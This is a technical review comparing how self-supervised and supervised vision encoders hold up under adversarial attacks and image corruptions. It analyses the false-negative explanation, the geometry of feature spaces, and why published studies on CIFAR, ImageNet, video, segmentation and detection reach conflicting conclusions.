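The self-supervised network came last under every attack on both datasets. Its lower clean accuracy does not account for the difference. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it lost 85% of its clean accuracy, compared with 81% for the cross-entropy network and 75% for the supervised contrastive one. The cross-entropy network's advantage is fairly small by this measure, and it almost disappears under FGSM at 8/255, with losses of 71% and 69%. The large gap on CIFAR-10 is mostly between the two contrastive networks.

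FGSM at 8/255 left more accuracy than AutoAttack did at 1/255, but only because FGSM is a much weaker attack. Under PGD at 8/255, the supervised and self-supervised networks both scored 0.0%, so the disagreement is only about which fails sooner. A strong attack at a very small budget comes closer to measuring how far each image is from a decision boundary, so it seems a better test of higher sensitivity than weak attacks such as FGSM, which Gupta and colleagues consider the best way to verify their claim.

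The accuracies also depend on how the attack was run. Gupta and colleagues report a second PGD test at the same ℓ2 budget of 0.25, apparently on the same two contrastive networks, since the clean accuracies match. The supervised network scored 24.8% and the self-supervised one 17.1%, compared with 18.4% and 8.3% in the table above. The supervised network did better both times, but the self-supervised network's accuracy changed by nearly nine points between the two tests, about as much as the gap between the networks.

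To check whether the classes are less separated, Gupta and colleagues compared distances between images on CIFAR-10. In the supervised contrastive network, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance between images of the same class. In the self-supervised network, it was only 1.19 times. This is good evidence that the classes are less separated without labels, but much weaker evidence that separation determines robustness, because any other difference between the two networks would also coincide with the robustness gap.

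On CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive learning did worse than cross-entropy in five of the six attack settings that Gupta and colleagues tried. That result casts some doubt on this explanation, under which the method should produce the most robust features because it explicitly pulls examples of the same class together.

### Support from other experiments

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet-50s for 200 epochs and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a range of perturbation sizes. Contrastive training without labels again gave the least robust network. Adding a cross-entropy loss or a supervised contrastive loss to the self-supervised loss made the features more robust, although the self-supervised loss presumably still contained false negatives.

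Ghofrani and colleagues' self-supervised networks were much less accurate than their supervised ones before any attack, which makes the comparison less even than Gupta and colleagues'. On CIFAR-10, the self-supervised network had a clean accuracy of 84.27%, against 93.56% for the supervised contrastive one. Ghofrani and colleagues also attacked the encoders directly, by maximizing the contrastive loss instead of the classifier's loss. At the smallest of three attack budgets, accuracy fell to 19.58% for the self-supervised network and 30.3% for the supervised contrastive one, relative drops of about 77% and 68%. On CIFAR-100, the drops were nearly equal, at 91% and 89%.

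Gupta and colleagues found a much larger gap for video. They trained an 18-layer video network to recognise human actions in short clips from two datasets, UCF101 and HMDB51. One version used labels and cross-entropy, and two others used the contrastive methods CVRL and TCLR. The best comparison is between CVRL and the supervised network on UCF101, because their clean accuracies were almost the same, at 60.2% and 59.4%. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, CVRL fell to 3.7% and the supervised network to 12.6%. TCLR started much higher, at 75.5%, and still fell to 4.0%.

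On HMDB51, the supervised network classified only 24.8% of clean clips correctly, compared with 35.2% for CVRL and 47.6% for TCLR. But under the same attack it scored highest, with 6.2% compared with 1.7% for CVRL and 2.0% for TCLR. This reversal is stronger evidence that the self-supervised features are more fragile than a difference in relative drop would be. But the video experiments included no supervised contrastive network, so they extend the finding to video without testing its explanation.

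The extra sensitivity extends beyond attacks. Gupta and colleagues also tested ImageNet encoders on pictures with ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. At the mildest of five levels, SimCLR's accuracy loss was on average 33% greater than the supervised network's, and SwAV's was 12% greater. BYOL, which uses no negative pairs, did about as well as the supervised network. SimCLR was robust to some changes in brightness and contrast, which it learns to ignore in training.

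Some results from Çağatan and colleagues support this case, although their overall conclusion is the opposite. They trained linear probes on CIFAR-10 using eight encoders pretrained on ImageNet, seven of them without labels. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, the supervised encoder lost 53% of its accuracy, while the others lost between 58% (SimCLR) and 79% (SwAV). The supervised encoder also lost the least on CIFAR-100. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, however, it lost the most, so this advantage applies to the frozen features.

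### Removing false negatives to test the cause

If false negatives cause the fragility, removing them should reduce it. Without labels, the training method has to guess which negative pairs are false. Gupta and colleagues propose a procedure that they call adaptive false negative cancellation:

1. For each image in a batch, compute the cosine similarity between its features and those of every other image.
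2. Treat any other image whose similarity exceeds a threshold ρ as a probable member of the same class.
3. Leave these images out of the negatives in the contrastive loss, so that they no longer repel the image in question.
4. Start with a high threshold and lower it gradually as training goes on.

The threshold starts high because an encoder's early features are poor, and a moderate similarity is then weak evidence about class. Similarities become more reliable later in training, so the procedure can remove more pairs. This adds negligible computation because the contrastive loss already requires the same similarities.

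It is unclear whether Gupta and colleagues make the images above the threshold attract each other. Their formula adds these images to the positives, which would have that effect, but in the text they explain that they avoid it because early guesses are often wrong and attracting the wrong images makes the network less robust. The difference matters for the explanation because attraction would tighten the classes directly, whereas cancellation only stops pushing images of the same class apart.

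Gupta and colleagues compared the procedure on CIFAR-10 with their own reimplementations of two earlier methods, which other researchers had designed to improve clean accuracy. False negative cancellation (FNC) uses a fixed threshold and also removes a set number of the most similar images in each batch. Incremental false negative detection (IFND) clusters the images and uses the clusters in place of labels.

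| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.7% | 13.7% |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9% | 14.7% |
| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1% | 15.1% |
| SimCLR, threshold fixed at 0.9 | 93.1% | 17.4% |
| SimCLR, threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 | 93.2% | 19.1% |
| SimCLR, threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 | 93.5% | 19.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% |

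The best version raised robust accuracy from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing slightly more than half of the gap to supervised contrastive training. (Gupta and colleagues' headline figure of 68% comes from FGSM at 16/255.) The comparison with the cross-entropy network is arguably more impressive, though they do not stress it. With adaptive cancellation, the self-supervised network overtook the cross-entropy one under AutoAttack at 1/255 and under both FGSM budgets. On CIFAR-10, changing how negatives were chosen was enough to eliminate the disadvantage relative to a standard classifier, without any adversarial training.

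This is the best evidence for Gupta and colleagues' explanation, because they changed the supposed cause and saw the effect change. But the procedure removes the most similar negatives whatever their class, so along with false negatives it removes some real ones, such as a small dog that looks like a cat. The gain could therefore come from weaker repulsion between close neighbours in general. To test this, one could use labels to remove exactly the negatives of the same class, and compare the result with removing equally many similar images of other classes.

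The results for FNC and IFND also fit this explanation poorly. Both methods raised clean accuracy by more than two points, which suggests that they identified a good share of the false negatives, but they raised robust accuracy by only 1.0 and 1.4 points. The methods with the best clean accuracy thus gained the least robustness, perhaps because they turned some wrongly matched images into positives, which Gupta and colleagues say is harmful.

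The number of false negatives doesn't predict the size of the gap very well either. False negatives are ten times rarer on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so if they caused the gap, it should be smaller on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, the difference in relative drop between self-supervised and supervised contrastive training did shrink, from about 11 percentage points to 3, but the difference between self-supervised training and cross-entropy grew slightly, from 4.7 points to 5.5. Gupta and colleagues also report a wide gap on ImageNet, where only about one negative in a thousand is false.

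On ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues found BYOL and DINO, which use no negative pairs, more robust than the contrastive methods on the same architecture, as their explanation implies. They expected SwAV to be fragile even though it also lacks negative pairs, because it forces images into groups of equal size and so spreads them evenly, as contrastive methods do. Çağatan and colleagues did not find this pattern in their CIFAR-10 probes, where BYOL lost 67% of its accuracy under FGSM and DINO 71%, compared with 58% for SimCLR.

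Methods that share the same false negatives can also differ widely in robustness. Çağatan and colleagues tested three versions of MoCo, all of which use InfoNCE, on ImageNet. Averaged over many attacks, the relative drop was 71% for the first version, 52% for the second and 46% for the third. They attribute most of the first improvement to the projection head, and suggest that the second came from an additional prediction network and larger batches. These attributions are uncertain because the public encoders they tested differ in several respects at once. But false negatives can't explain a 25-point difference between methods that all have them, and they are probably one influence among several.

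### The geometry of even spreading

Gupta and colleagues' derivation starts from the surface area A of the sphere. If C classes share the sphere equally, each gets an area of A/C, and they take the distance from the centre of a class to its boundary to be proportional to this area. If N images are spread evenly, each has an area of A/N to itself, and they take this as a lower limit on the distance between images of the same class. Dividing one by the other gives a separation of at most

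(A/C) / (A/N) = N/C,

which for the 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10 is 5,000. With supervised contrastive training, the distance between images of the same class can shrink towards zero, so the separation can grow without limit. It must therefore end up larger than in the self-supervised case.

The measured ratios were 1.19 and 1.98, far below 5,000, because distance is not proportional to area. On a globe, a region with four times the area is only about twice as wide. The surface of a sphere in d dimensions has d − 1 dimensions, so a region's width grows roughly as the (d − 1)th root of its area.

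The effect is easy to work out for a sphere in 128 dimensions, the size that Wu and colleagues used, although this calculation is not one that Gupta and colleagues make. A class has 5,000 times the area of a single image, so its width should be greater by a factor of

5,000^(1/127) ≈ 1.07.

The root rule is accurate only for small regions, and these are large. Under the exact formula for a round cap on the sphere, a cap that covers a tenth of the surface extends 83.5° from its centre and one that covers one part in 50,000 extends 69.3°, a ratio of 1.20. By either calculation, a 5,000-fold difference in area produces a difference of a fifth or less in width.

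Average distances differ even less, because two random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If the images were spread perfectly evenly and each of ten classes occupied the most compact region possible, the average cosine would still be only about 0.024 between images of the same class and about −0.003 between images of different classes. If we measure distance as one minus the cosine, the average distance between images of different classes is only about 1.03 times that between images of the same class (1.0027 / 0.976).

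This correction helps Gupta and colleagues in one respect, because it makes even spreading look worse for class separation than they had supposed. But it also shows that their self-supervised features were not perfectly even in so many dimensions, because 1.19 is well above 1.03. The encoder had gathered images of the same class to some extent despite the false negatives. (If the features come from before SimCLR's projection head, they need not be evenly spread at all.)

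The correction also makes the ratio look like a crude measure of fragility. A classifier on the self-supervised features labeled 92.7% of clean images correctly even though the ratio was only 1.19. In a space with many dimensions, classes can be easy to tell apart while their average distances are almost equal, since a classifier needs only a few directions in which they differ. An attack's success depends on the distance from each image to the nearest boundary, which an average over all pairs of images reflects only roughly.

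### Whether separated classes are harder to attack

Gupta and colleagues treat it as intuitive that separating features more widely makes a network more robust. They point out that adversarial examples exist because images lie close to boundaries in feature space, and they assume that networks are smooth enough that a larger distance between features requires a larger change in pixels.

Comparing distances between classes in feature space is a fair way to compare two encoders' robustness only if the same change to the pixels can move the features about equally far in both. Suppose that an image's features lie a distance m from the nearest boundary, and that a change of size ε to the image moves them by at most K·ε. The attacker then needs a change of at least m/K. For an encoder with m = 2 and K = 10, this guaranteed minimum is 0.2. For one with m = 1 and K = 3, it is 0.33, even though the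 features are only half as far from the boundary. The argument about false negatives does not show that K is about the same for both encoders.

Some evidence suggests that the movement of features under attack matters. Ghofrani and colleagues compared the features of clean and attacked images layer by layer. In normally trained networks, the two became very different towards the last layers, whether or not the networks were trained with labels. In adversarially trained networks they stayed similar, and training against stronger attacks made them more similar.

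Supervised networks offer a more direct test of separation, because their classes become extremely well separated late in training. Papyan and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that if training continues after a network stops making errors on its training images, the features of each class shrink towards a single point. The points for different classes move as far apart as they can, at equal angles to each other (about 96° with ten classes). This is called neural collapse, and the resulting arrangement is close to the ideal one that Gupta and colleagues describe for supervised contrastive learning.

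Papyan and colleagues found that robustness improved as the classes collapsed. They tested three network designs on seven datasets, using 100 test images per network and an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The size of this change, relative to the length of the image vector, grew between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch. The median gain was 0.025 and the mean 0.245, so a few of the 21 networks must have gained far more than the rest. This result favours the class-separation explanation, but it is a correlation, and other properties of the network also change during those epochs.

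Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long enough for neural collapse to occur, and then attacked them with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. When the attack targeted a particular wrong class, the features of the perturbed image moved almost exactly to the centre of that class. The wide gaps between classes therefore offered no protection at this perturbation size.

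Su and colleagues also looked at networks trained to resist attacks. Standard adversarial training produced collapsed classes too, but features within a class varied more than in the fragile networks. They also tested TRADES, a variant that trains on clean images and penalizes any difference between the network's predictions for an image and for its attacked version. TRADES networks fitted the training data equally well but showed much less collapse. Tight classes are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

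These results are compatible with Papyan and colleagues' finding, since collapse may increase the smallest perturbation that fools a network but still leave it below 8/255. They also don't rule out a weaker version of Gupta and colleagues' claim, that separation helps against very small perturbations when networks are otherwise alike.

Separation is probably not the main reason why robustness differs between the training methods that Çağatan and colleagues compared. They measured distances within and between classes for the CIFAR-10 features of their eight encoders, and found no meaningful correlation with robustness, either with linear probes or after fine-tuning. A moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed, though, because eight encoders are few for a test of this kind, and these also differ in training length and random alterations.

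## The case that these features are sturdier than supervised ones

Gupta and colleagues attribute the fragility they measured to the way instance discrimination spaces images out. The opposing argument is that training on labels encourages a network to use any pattern that helps predict them, including faint ones that an attacker can easily overwrite. Training without labels does not encourage this, so the resulting features may depend less on these patterns.

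### Fragile cues

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks work because ordinary images contain patterns that predict the class well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. They define this for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is a function f that gives each image a number. It is useful if, for some positive ρ,

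average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ,

and robustly useful if it stays useful under the worst permitted perturbation δ:

average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can, on average, make it point to the wrong class. On this view, a supervised network is easy to attack because it has learned such features, which do predict the label in unaltered images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether such cues are useful to networks trained without labels. They followed Ilyas and colleagues' recipe for a training set in which only fragile cues match the labels. For example, they would take a picture of a cat and a randomly chosen second picture, say of a truck. They changed the truck picture slightly, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that an ordinary supervised network would compute features for it as close as possible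 to the cat's. They labelled the result "cat", though it still looked like a truck. Because the starting pictures were random, what a person sees in the new training set is unrelated to the labels, and only the faint added pattern matches them.

Li and colleagues also made a set of robust cues in the same way, but with an adversarially trained network and no limit on how much the pictures could change. Small changes to a picture hardly affect such a network's features, so the pictures have to change visibly.

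They then trained networks on each set with labels, with SimCLR, with a masked autoencoder (which fills in hidden parts of an image) and with a diffusion model (which removes added noise). A linear probe trained on the same set then classified ordinary test images. The table gives its accuracy as a share of what the same method achieves when trained on ordinary images. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

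| Training method | CIFAR-10, fragile cues | CIFAR-10, robust cues | Tiny-ImageNet, fragile cues | Tiny-ImageNet, robust cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 91.4% | 88.0% | 64.5% | 88.0% |
| SimCLR | 43.3% | 79.1% | 7.4% | 77.5% |
| Masked autoencoder | 30.7% | 89.6% | 13.4% | 69.1% |
| Diffusion model | 51.2% | 83.1% | 14.1% | 86.1% |

The fragile cues are nearly as good as real images for supervised training on CIFAR-10, but much less useful for the other three methods. Li and colleagues conclude that these cues are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

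The result is less surprising than it looks, because the SimCLR encoder never sees the labels and trains on nearly ordinary photographs, so it probably learns ordinary features. The probe fails because its labels match only the faint pattern, little of which reaches SimCLR's features. The result still supports the idea that networks trained without labels make little use of the fragile cues that supervised networks use.

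But SimCLR encoders have fragile cues of their own. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with patterns built against a SimCLR encoder, starting from random noise. A new SimCLR encoder trained on these patterns reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a supervised network reached only 18.7%. The two kinds of training seem to have different weaknesses, but the experiment does not show that SimCLR's are smaller. When they attacked the networks directly with AutoAttack at 4/255, SimCLR classified 0.22% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the supervised network 0.00%. Training SimCLR on the robust cues alone, with the supervised network's fragile cues removed from the data, barely changed its accuracy (0.23%).

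The difference in weaknesses matters when an attacker has to build the attack on a substitute network. Li and colleagues found that perturbations made for one supervised network worked well against supervised networks with other architectures, but poorly against networks trained in other ways, even when the architecture was the same. A self-supervised encoder may therefore be safer than a supervised one if the attacker wrongly assumes it was trained with labels.

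Measured robustness also depends on which loss the attack raises. In one of their tests, a classifier with 78.5% clean accuracy kept 70.3% accuracy when the attack raised the contrastive loss, but only 0.8% when it raised the classification loss. Testing only the contrastive attack would have made the classifier look robust.

### Seven self-supervised encoders and a supervised one

Finding out which features are sturdier overall requires attacking both kinds. Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, considered the same idea about labels and found that contrastive features resisted perturbations better than supervised ones. Çağatan and colleagues made a much broader comparison, with seven self-supervised ResNet-50s and the standard supervised ResNet-50 from the PyTorch library. All eight encoders were pretrained on the same 1.28 million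 ImageNet images and were the best versions their developers had released.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) list 34 attack settings in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. Eighteen compute a separate perturbation for each image. These include FGSM and PGD at budgets of 0.25/255 and 1/255, attacks that need no gradients, and one that changes a single pixel. The other 16 use universal perturbations. Some of these are computed from images and labels, some from images alone, and some from the network alone, for instance by finding a pattern that pushes its inner layers to extreme values.

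The table shows relative drops on ImageNet, averaged over each group of attacks.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Drop, per-image attacks | Drop, universal perturbations | Drop, all 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 54% | 36% | 46% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 56% | 39% | 48% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 54% | 42% | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 54% | 43% | 49% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 61% | 44% | 53% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 64% | 44% | 55% |
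| Supervised | 76.1% | 59% | 50% | 55% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 63% | 50% | 57% |

MoCo v3 did best on both measures of robustness. It kept 40.5% accuracy on average, compared with 34.5% for the supervised network, although its clean accuracy was lower.

On ImageNet, DINO only matched the supervised network's overall robustness and SwAV did slightly worse, so Çağatan and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the self-supervised encoders as consistently more robust. Under per-image attacks alone, the supervised network lost less than SimCLR, SwAV and DINO. Most of the self-supervised advantage comes from universal perturbations, where MoCo v3 leads the supervised network by 14 percentage points, compared with about 4 under per-image attacks. Universal perturbations make up nearly half of the settings, so the overall average depends a good deal on how many Çağatan and colleagues chose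 to include.

The results also fit poorly with the false-negative explanation, since the most robust encoder uses negative pairs, while DINO, which did worst under per-image attacks, uses none. However, a comparison of public encoders can't isolate the effect of labels either, and this one includes only one supervised network. A different supervised recipe might have changed the baseline's score by several points, enough to change its rank.

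### From MoCo v1 to MoCo v3

MoCo v3 was clearly more robust than SimCLR, although both use InfoNCE. The ImageNet results for the three versions of MoCo, split by type of attack, give some clues about why.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Drop, per-image attacks | Drop, universal perturbations | Drop, all 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 66% | 77% | 71% |
| MoCo v2 | 67.7% | 64% | 39% | 52% |
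| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 54% | 36% | 46% |

Moving from v1 to v2 halved the loss under universal perturbations but made little difference against per-image attacks, while moving from v2 to v3 helped mainly against per-image attacks.

Çağatan and colleagues credit the first gain mainly to the projection head rather than the stronger random alterations added with it. They credit the second to larger batches and a prediction head, a small extra network that BYOL also uses. Version 3 also dropped the queue of stored vectors.

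No public MoCo encoders isolate these changes, so Çağatan and colleagues compared variants of BYOL instead. Variants with batch sizes of 128 and 512 lost 56% to 57% under per-image attacks and 41% to 43% under universal ones, close to standard BYOL's 56% and 39%. That suggests batch size matters little, so the prediction head is the likelier cause of the gain in MoCo v3. A variant without colour changes and another with only crops and colour changes both lost 60% under per-image attacks, and lost 46% and 48% respectively under universal ones.

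Çağatan and colleagues call the effect of the alterations modest, but against universal perturbations it is 7 to 9 points, close to the 11-point gap between BYOL and the supervised network. Stronger alterations could therefore explain part of the 38-point improvement from MoCo v1 to v2. They are unlikely to explain all of it, so the projection head probably matters, but a proper test would add the head to MoCo v1 and change nothing else.

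Çağatan and colleagues also suggest that the slowly changing second encoder contributes to robustness, since MoCo v3 and BYOL both have one. This seems doubtful, because MoCo v1 has one too and was the least robust network they tested, and DINO's teacher is also a moving average.

Longer training made little difference to robustness. Between 100 and 1,000 epochs, MoCo v3's clean accuracy rose from 68.9% to 74.6%, while its relative drop fell from 56% to 54% under per-image attacks and from 40% to 36% under universal ones. SwAV improved by similar amounts between 100 and 800 epochs. At least for these two methods, raising clean accuracy through longer training does not seem to reduce robustness.

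The network design mattered more, but its effect varied by method. Çağatan and colleagues compared the ResNet-50s with vision transformers of similar size, which process an image as a sequence of patches. With a transformer, DINO's overall drop shrank from 55% to 46%, but MoCo v3's grew from 46% to 61%. They had to adapt some of the universal attacks, which were designed for networks like ResNet, so comparisons between the two designs are less reliable than those among ResNets. Even so, a method's rank among ResNet-50s may be a poor guide to its rank on another architecture.

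Çağatan and colleagues did not test Wu and colleagues' 2018 method. The closest network they tested is MoCo v1, which also compares each image with a large store of earlier feature vectors and lacks the projection head that later methods added. It kept only 17.4% accuracy on average, about half of what the supervised network kept. If the original method behaves like MoCo v1, its features are more fragile than supervised ones, and the favourable results apply only to its descendants. That is a guess based on one related network, and MoCo v1's slow encoder and queue could make it behave differently from the original.

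### Transfer to other datasets

Çağatan and colleagues also trained linear probes on nine other image collections, including aircraft, cars, flowers, food, pets and textures, and used the same attacks as on ImageNet. Averaged over all nine, MoCo v3 again had the smallest relative drop, 51%. The supervised network and SwAV had the largest, 60%, and the other five lost between 54% and 57%.

Encoders that were vulnerable on ImageNet were generally vulnerable here too. The rank correlation (1 means the same order) between the two sets of relative drops was 0.93 over all attacks and 0.79 for per-image attacks.

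These averages may overstate the robustness of the self-supervised encoders, because most of them were also more accurate before any attack. On cars, for example, MoCo v3 classified 63.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 47.1% for the supervised network. A classifier that is often wrong on clean images probably gets many of its correct answers by a narrow margin, so it may lose a larger share of them under attack.

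SimCLR allows a fairer comparison, since its clean accuracy was within about three and a half points of the supervised network's on every dataset except pets. Under per-image attacks, SimCLR had the smaller relative drop in accuracy on aircraft, cars, flowers, food and Caltech-101 (a collection of everyday objects). On flowers, where the clean accuracies were nearly equal, SimCLR lost 56% of its accuracy and the supervised network lost 62%. The supervised network did better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and textures, and they tied on pets. SimCLR's advantage was clearer under universal perturbations, where it had the smaller drop on eight of the nine datasets. So there seems to be some advantage that clean accuracy can't explain, but for SimCLR it is small and depends on the images.

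Çağatan and colleagues looked for the source of the remaining differences in the linear classifier on top of the encoder. Under FGSM, they measured how far the encoder's features f and the class scores l turned away from their original directions, and took the ratio

D = average of (1 − cos(l, l_attacked)) / average of (1 − cos(f, f_attacked)).

A high D means the classifier turns a small change in the features into a large change in the scores. On CIFAR-10, D was 3.1 for SwAV, the most fragile encoder in this test, and 1.5 for SimCLR, the sturdiest of the self-supervised ones. A regression on D and a similar ratio for the size of the changes accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in vulnerability among the frozen encoders, depending on the dataset.

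With two predictors and only eight encoders, chance would account for about 29% on average, so the lower figure is weak evidence and the higher one is moderately good. If the pattern is real, a probe's fragility depends on both the encoder and how the linear classifier uses its features.

### Fine-tuning, segmentation and detection

Fine-tuning the encoder instead of freezing it reduced the advantage of self-supervised over supervised pretraining. It also made the networks more robust on average, cutting the relative drop under per-image attacks from 60% to 49%. MoCo v3 still did best, with a drop of 45%.

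After fine-tuning, an encoder's vulnerability on ImageNet was also no longer a good predictor of its vulnerability to per-image attacks. The rank correlation fell to 0.12, from 0.79 with linear probes. For universal perturbations, it remained high at 0.88. Çağatan and colleagues infer that weaknesses to universal patterns lie deep in the network and persist through further training, while weaknesses to per-image attacks depend more on the fine-tuning itself. This is plausible, but correlations from eight encoders are very uncertain, and even the fall from 0.79 to 0.12 could partly be due to chance.

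In segmentation, a network labels every pixel of an image. Çağatan and colleagues put the same segmentation network on top of each frozen encoder and scored it by how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. On the Pascal VOC dataset, seven attacks reduced the self-supervised encoders' average scores by 73% to 76% and the supervised encoder's by 78%. But on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the supervised encoder lost 74%, slightly less than any of the others.

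Çağatan and colleagues think these attacks mainly exploit the segmentation network, so that the encoder beneath it hardly matters. The attacks may also be too strong to show a difference between encoders. On Pascal VOC, two of the seven attacks reduced every network's score to less than 1 out of 100. Weaker attacks might still show a difference.

The results for object detection, in which a network finds objects and draws boxes around them, are more mixed. Çağatan and colleagues used two datasets and measured mean average precision, a score that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. On INRIA Person, a dataset of pedestrians, the supervised network lost 79% with frozen encoders, while the self-supervised networks lost between 75% (Barlow Twins and DINO) and 85% (SimCLR). VICReg, among the most robust encoders on ImageNet, lost 84%. When they trained the encoders along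 with the detector, the supervised network lost the most, 89% compared with 72% to 83% for the others. It also lost the most on COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes, at 67% compared with 50% to 60% for the self-supervised encoders.

Self-supervised pretraining thus kept an advantage in two of the three detection tests, a better result than Çağatan and colleagues suggest when they describe the advantage as diminishing. But the encoders ranked differently from test to test, so anyone choosing one for detection should attack the complete detector rather than rely on ImageNet results.

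## Why studies of the same networks reach opposite conclusions

Gupta and colleagues and Çağatan and colleagues both attacked public encoders pretrained on ImageNet, and some of the encoders are the same. Çağatan and colleagues write that their findings contradict the earlier ones, but the measurements disagree much less than the conclusions do. Both studies ran FGSM at 0.25/255 on ResNet-50s, with these results:

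| ResNet-50 | Accuracy, Gupta and colleagues | Accuracy, Çağatan and colleagues | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.2% | 38.8% | 50% and 49% |
| BYOL | 39.4% | 39.4% | 47% in both |
| SimCLR | 24.3% | 24.3% | 65% in both |
| SwAV | 23.4% | 24.7% | 69% and 67% |
| MoCo v3 | not tested | 42.7% | 43% |
| Barlow Twins | not tested | 42.4% | 40% |
| VICReg | not tested | 42.4% | 40% |
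| DINO | not tested | 24.7% | 67% |

In the four rows that the studies share, the accuracies differ by less than 1.5 percentage points. For SimCLR and BYOL they are practically identical, as are the clean accuracies, so both teams almost certainly tested the same trained networks. The later study replicates the earlier one on this attack, so the disagreement must come from the rows that appear in only one study, from the other attacks, or from how each team summarized its results.

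### Which methods each study included

Gupta and colleagues tested three self-supervised ResNet-50s. SimCLR and SwAV lost far more accuracy than the supervised network, and BYOL lost slightly less. Çağatan and colleagues added four more networks, three of which did much better than the supervised one. Over all 18 of their per-image attacks, MoCo v3, BYOL, Barlow Twins and VICReg were more robust than the supervised network, while SimCLR, SwAV and DINO were less robust. A slightly different selection of networks could therefore have produced the opposite majority.

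The two teams also made claims about different groups of methods. Gupta and colleagues' explanation concerns contrastive training and SwAV, so the good results of MoCo v3, a contrastive method, conflict with it, but those of BYOL, Barlow Twins and VICReg do not.

MoCo v3 is an exception even in the later study's own data. Çağatan and colleagues tested four contrastive ResNet-50s. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, MoCo v1 lost 74% of its accuracy, MoCo v2 67%, SimCLR 65% and MoCo v3 43%, compared with 49% for the supervised network. So contrastive training does not always make features more fragile than supervised training does, although three of these four encoders were more fragile.

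### Architecture and the supervised baseline

Gupta and colleagues tested MoCo v3 with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which has about four times as many parameters as a ResNet-50. They compared it with a supervised transformer of the same design. The table combines their transformer results with the later study's ResNet results, showing relative drops under FGSM at 0.25/255.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
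|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 49% | 24% |
| MoCo v3 | 43% | 39% |
| DINO | 67% | 25% |

MoCo v3 is more robust than its supervised counterpart when both are ResNets, but less robust when both are transformers. The comparison reverses mainly because the supervised network's relative drop is half as large for the transformer as for the ResNet, while MoCo v3's hardly differs. The same reversal occurs at 1/255, where MoCo v3 loses 79% as a ResNet and 83% as a transformer, while the supervised network loses 84% and 46%.

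Çağatan and colleagues also attacked the transformer versions of MoCo v3 and DINO, and their FGSM accuracies match the earlier ones to two decimal places. But they did not include a supervised transformer, so they could not see that MoCo v3 does worse than one. They claim that self-supervised encoders are more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet, but their evidence supports this only for ResNets.

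Comparing across designs causes problems beyond the missing baseline. Çağatan and colleagues cite DINO's fragility as evidence against the earlier claim that methods without negative pairs are more robust. But they found that fragility in a ResNet-50, while Gupta and colleagues had tested DINO only as a transformer. Where both teams tested the same DINO network, they agree that it is fairly robust for one without adversarial training.

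It is unclear why the supervised transformer did so much better than the supervised ResNet. Gupta and colleagues do not attribute this to the architecture, because others have found that convolutional networks such as ResNet can be about as robust with the right training. Supervised transformers usually train with stronger random alterations and more regularization than the standard ResNet-50, so the training recipe could explain much of the gap. If so, differences in training recipe could also explain why the supervised ResNet-50 did worse than the best self-supervised one. That gap is only 9 percentage points of relative drop under FGSM, compared with 25 between the two supervised networks.

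### What the averages hide

Gupta and colleagues report results for each attack separately. Çağatan and colleagues also do this in their supplement, but they base their main conclusions on averages across attacks of very different strength.

Five of their 18 per-image attacks left every ResNet-50 with at least three-quarters of its clean accuracy. One of these changes a single pixel. Another, SPSA, estimates the gradient from random changes to the image. TIFGSM and TAP are designed to produce perturbations that also fool other networks, which can make them less effective against the network under attack. The fifth, Jitter, is designed to spread the errors over more classes. Six other attacks left every network with about 5% accuracy or less. These eleven attacks do little to separate the networks, but they make up most of the average. The five weak attacks alone account for 60% of the supervised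 network's average.

If we average only the other seven attacks, the relative drops range from 48% to 70% instead of 54% to 64%. The supervised network loses 58%, MoCo v3 50% and SimCLR 66%. The same four encoders are more robust than the supervised one and the same three are less robust, but the differences are about twice as large. Each team's claim therefore looks stronger for its own group of methods.

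Two of the six strongest attacks, CW and EADEN, search for a small change that causes an error, without a fixed budget. EADEN succeeded on every image with all eight networks, so they all scored zero. The useful result of such an attack is the size of the change it needed, because an encoder that fails only after a fairly large change gets the same zero accuracy as one that fails after a tiny change.

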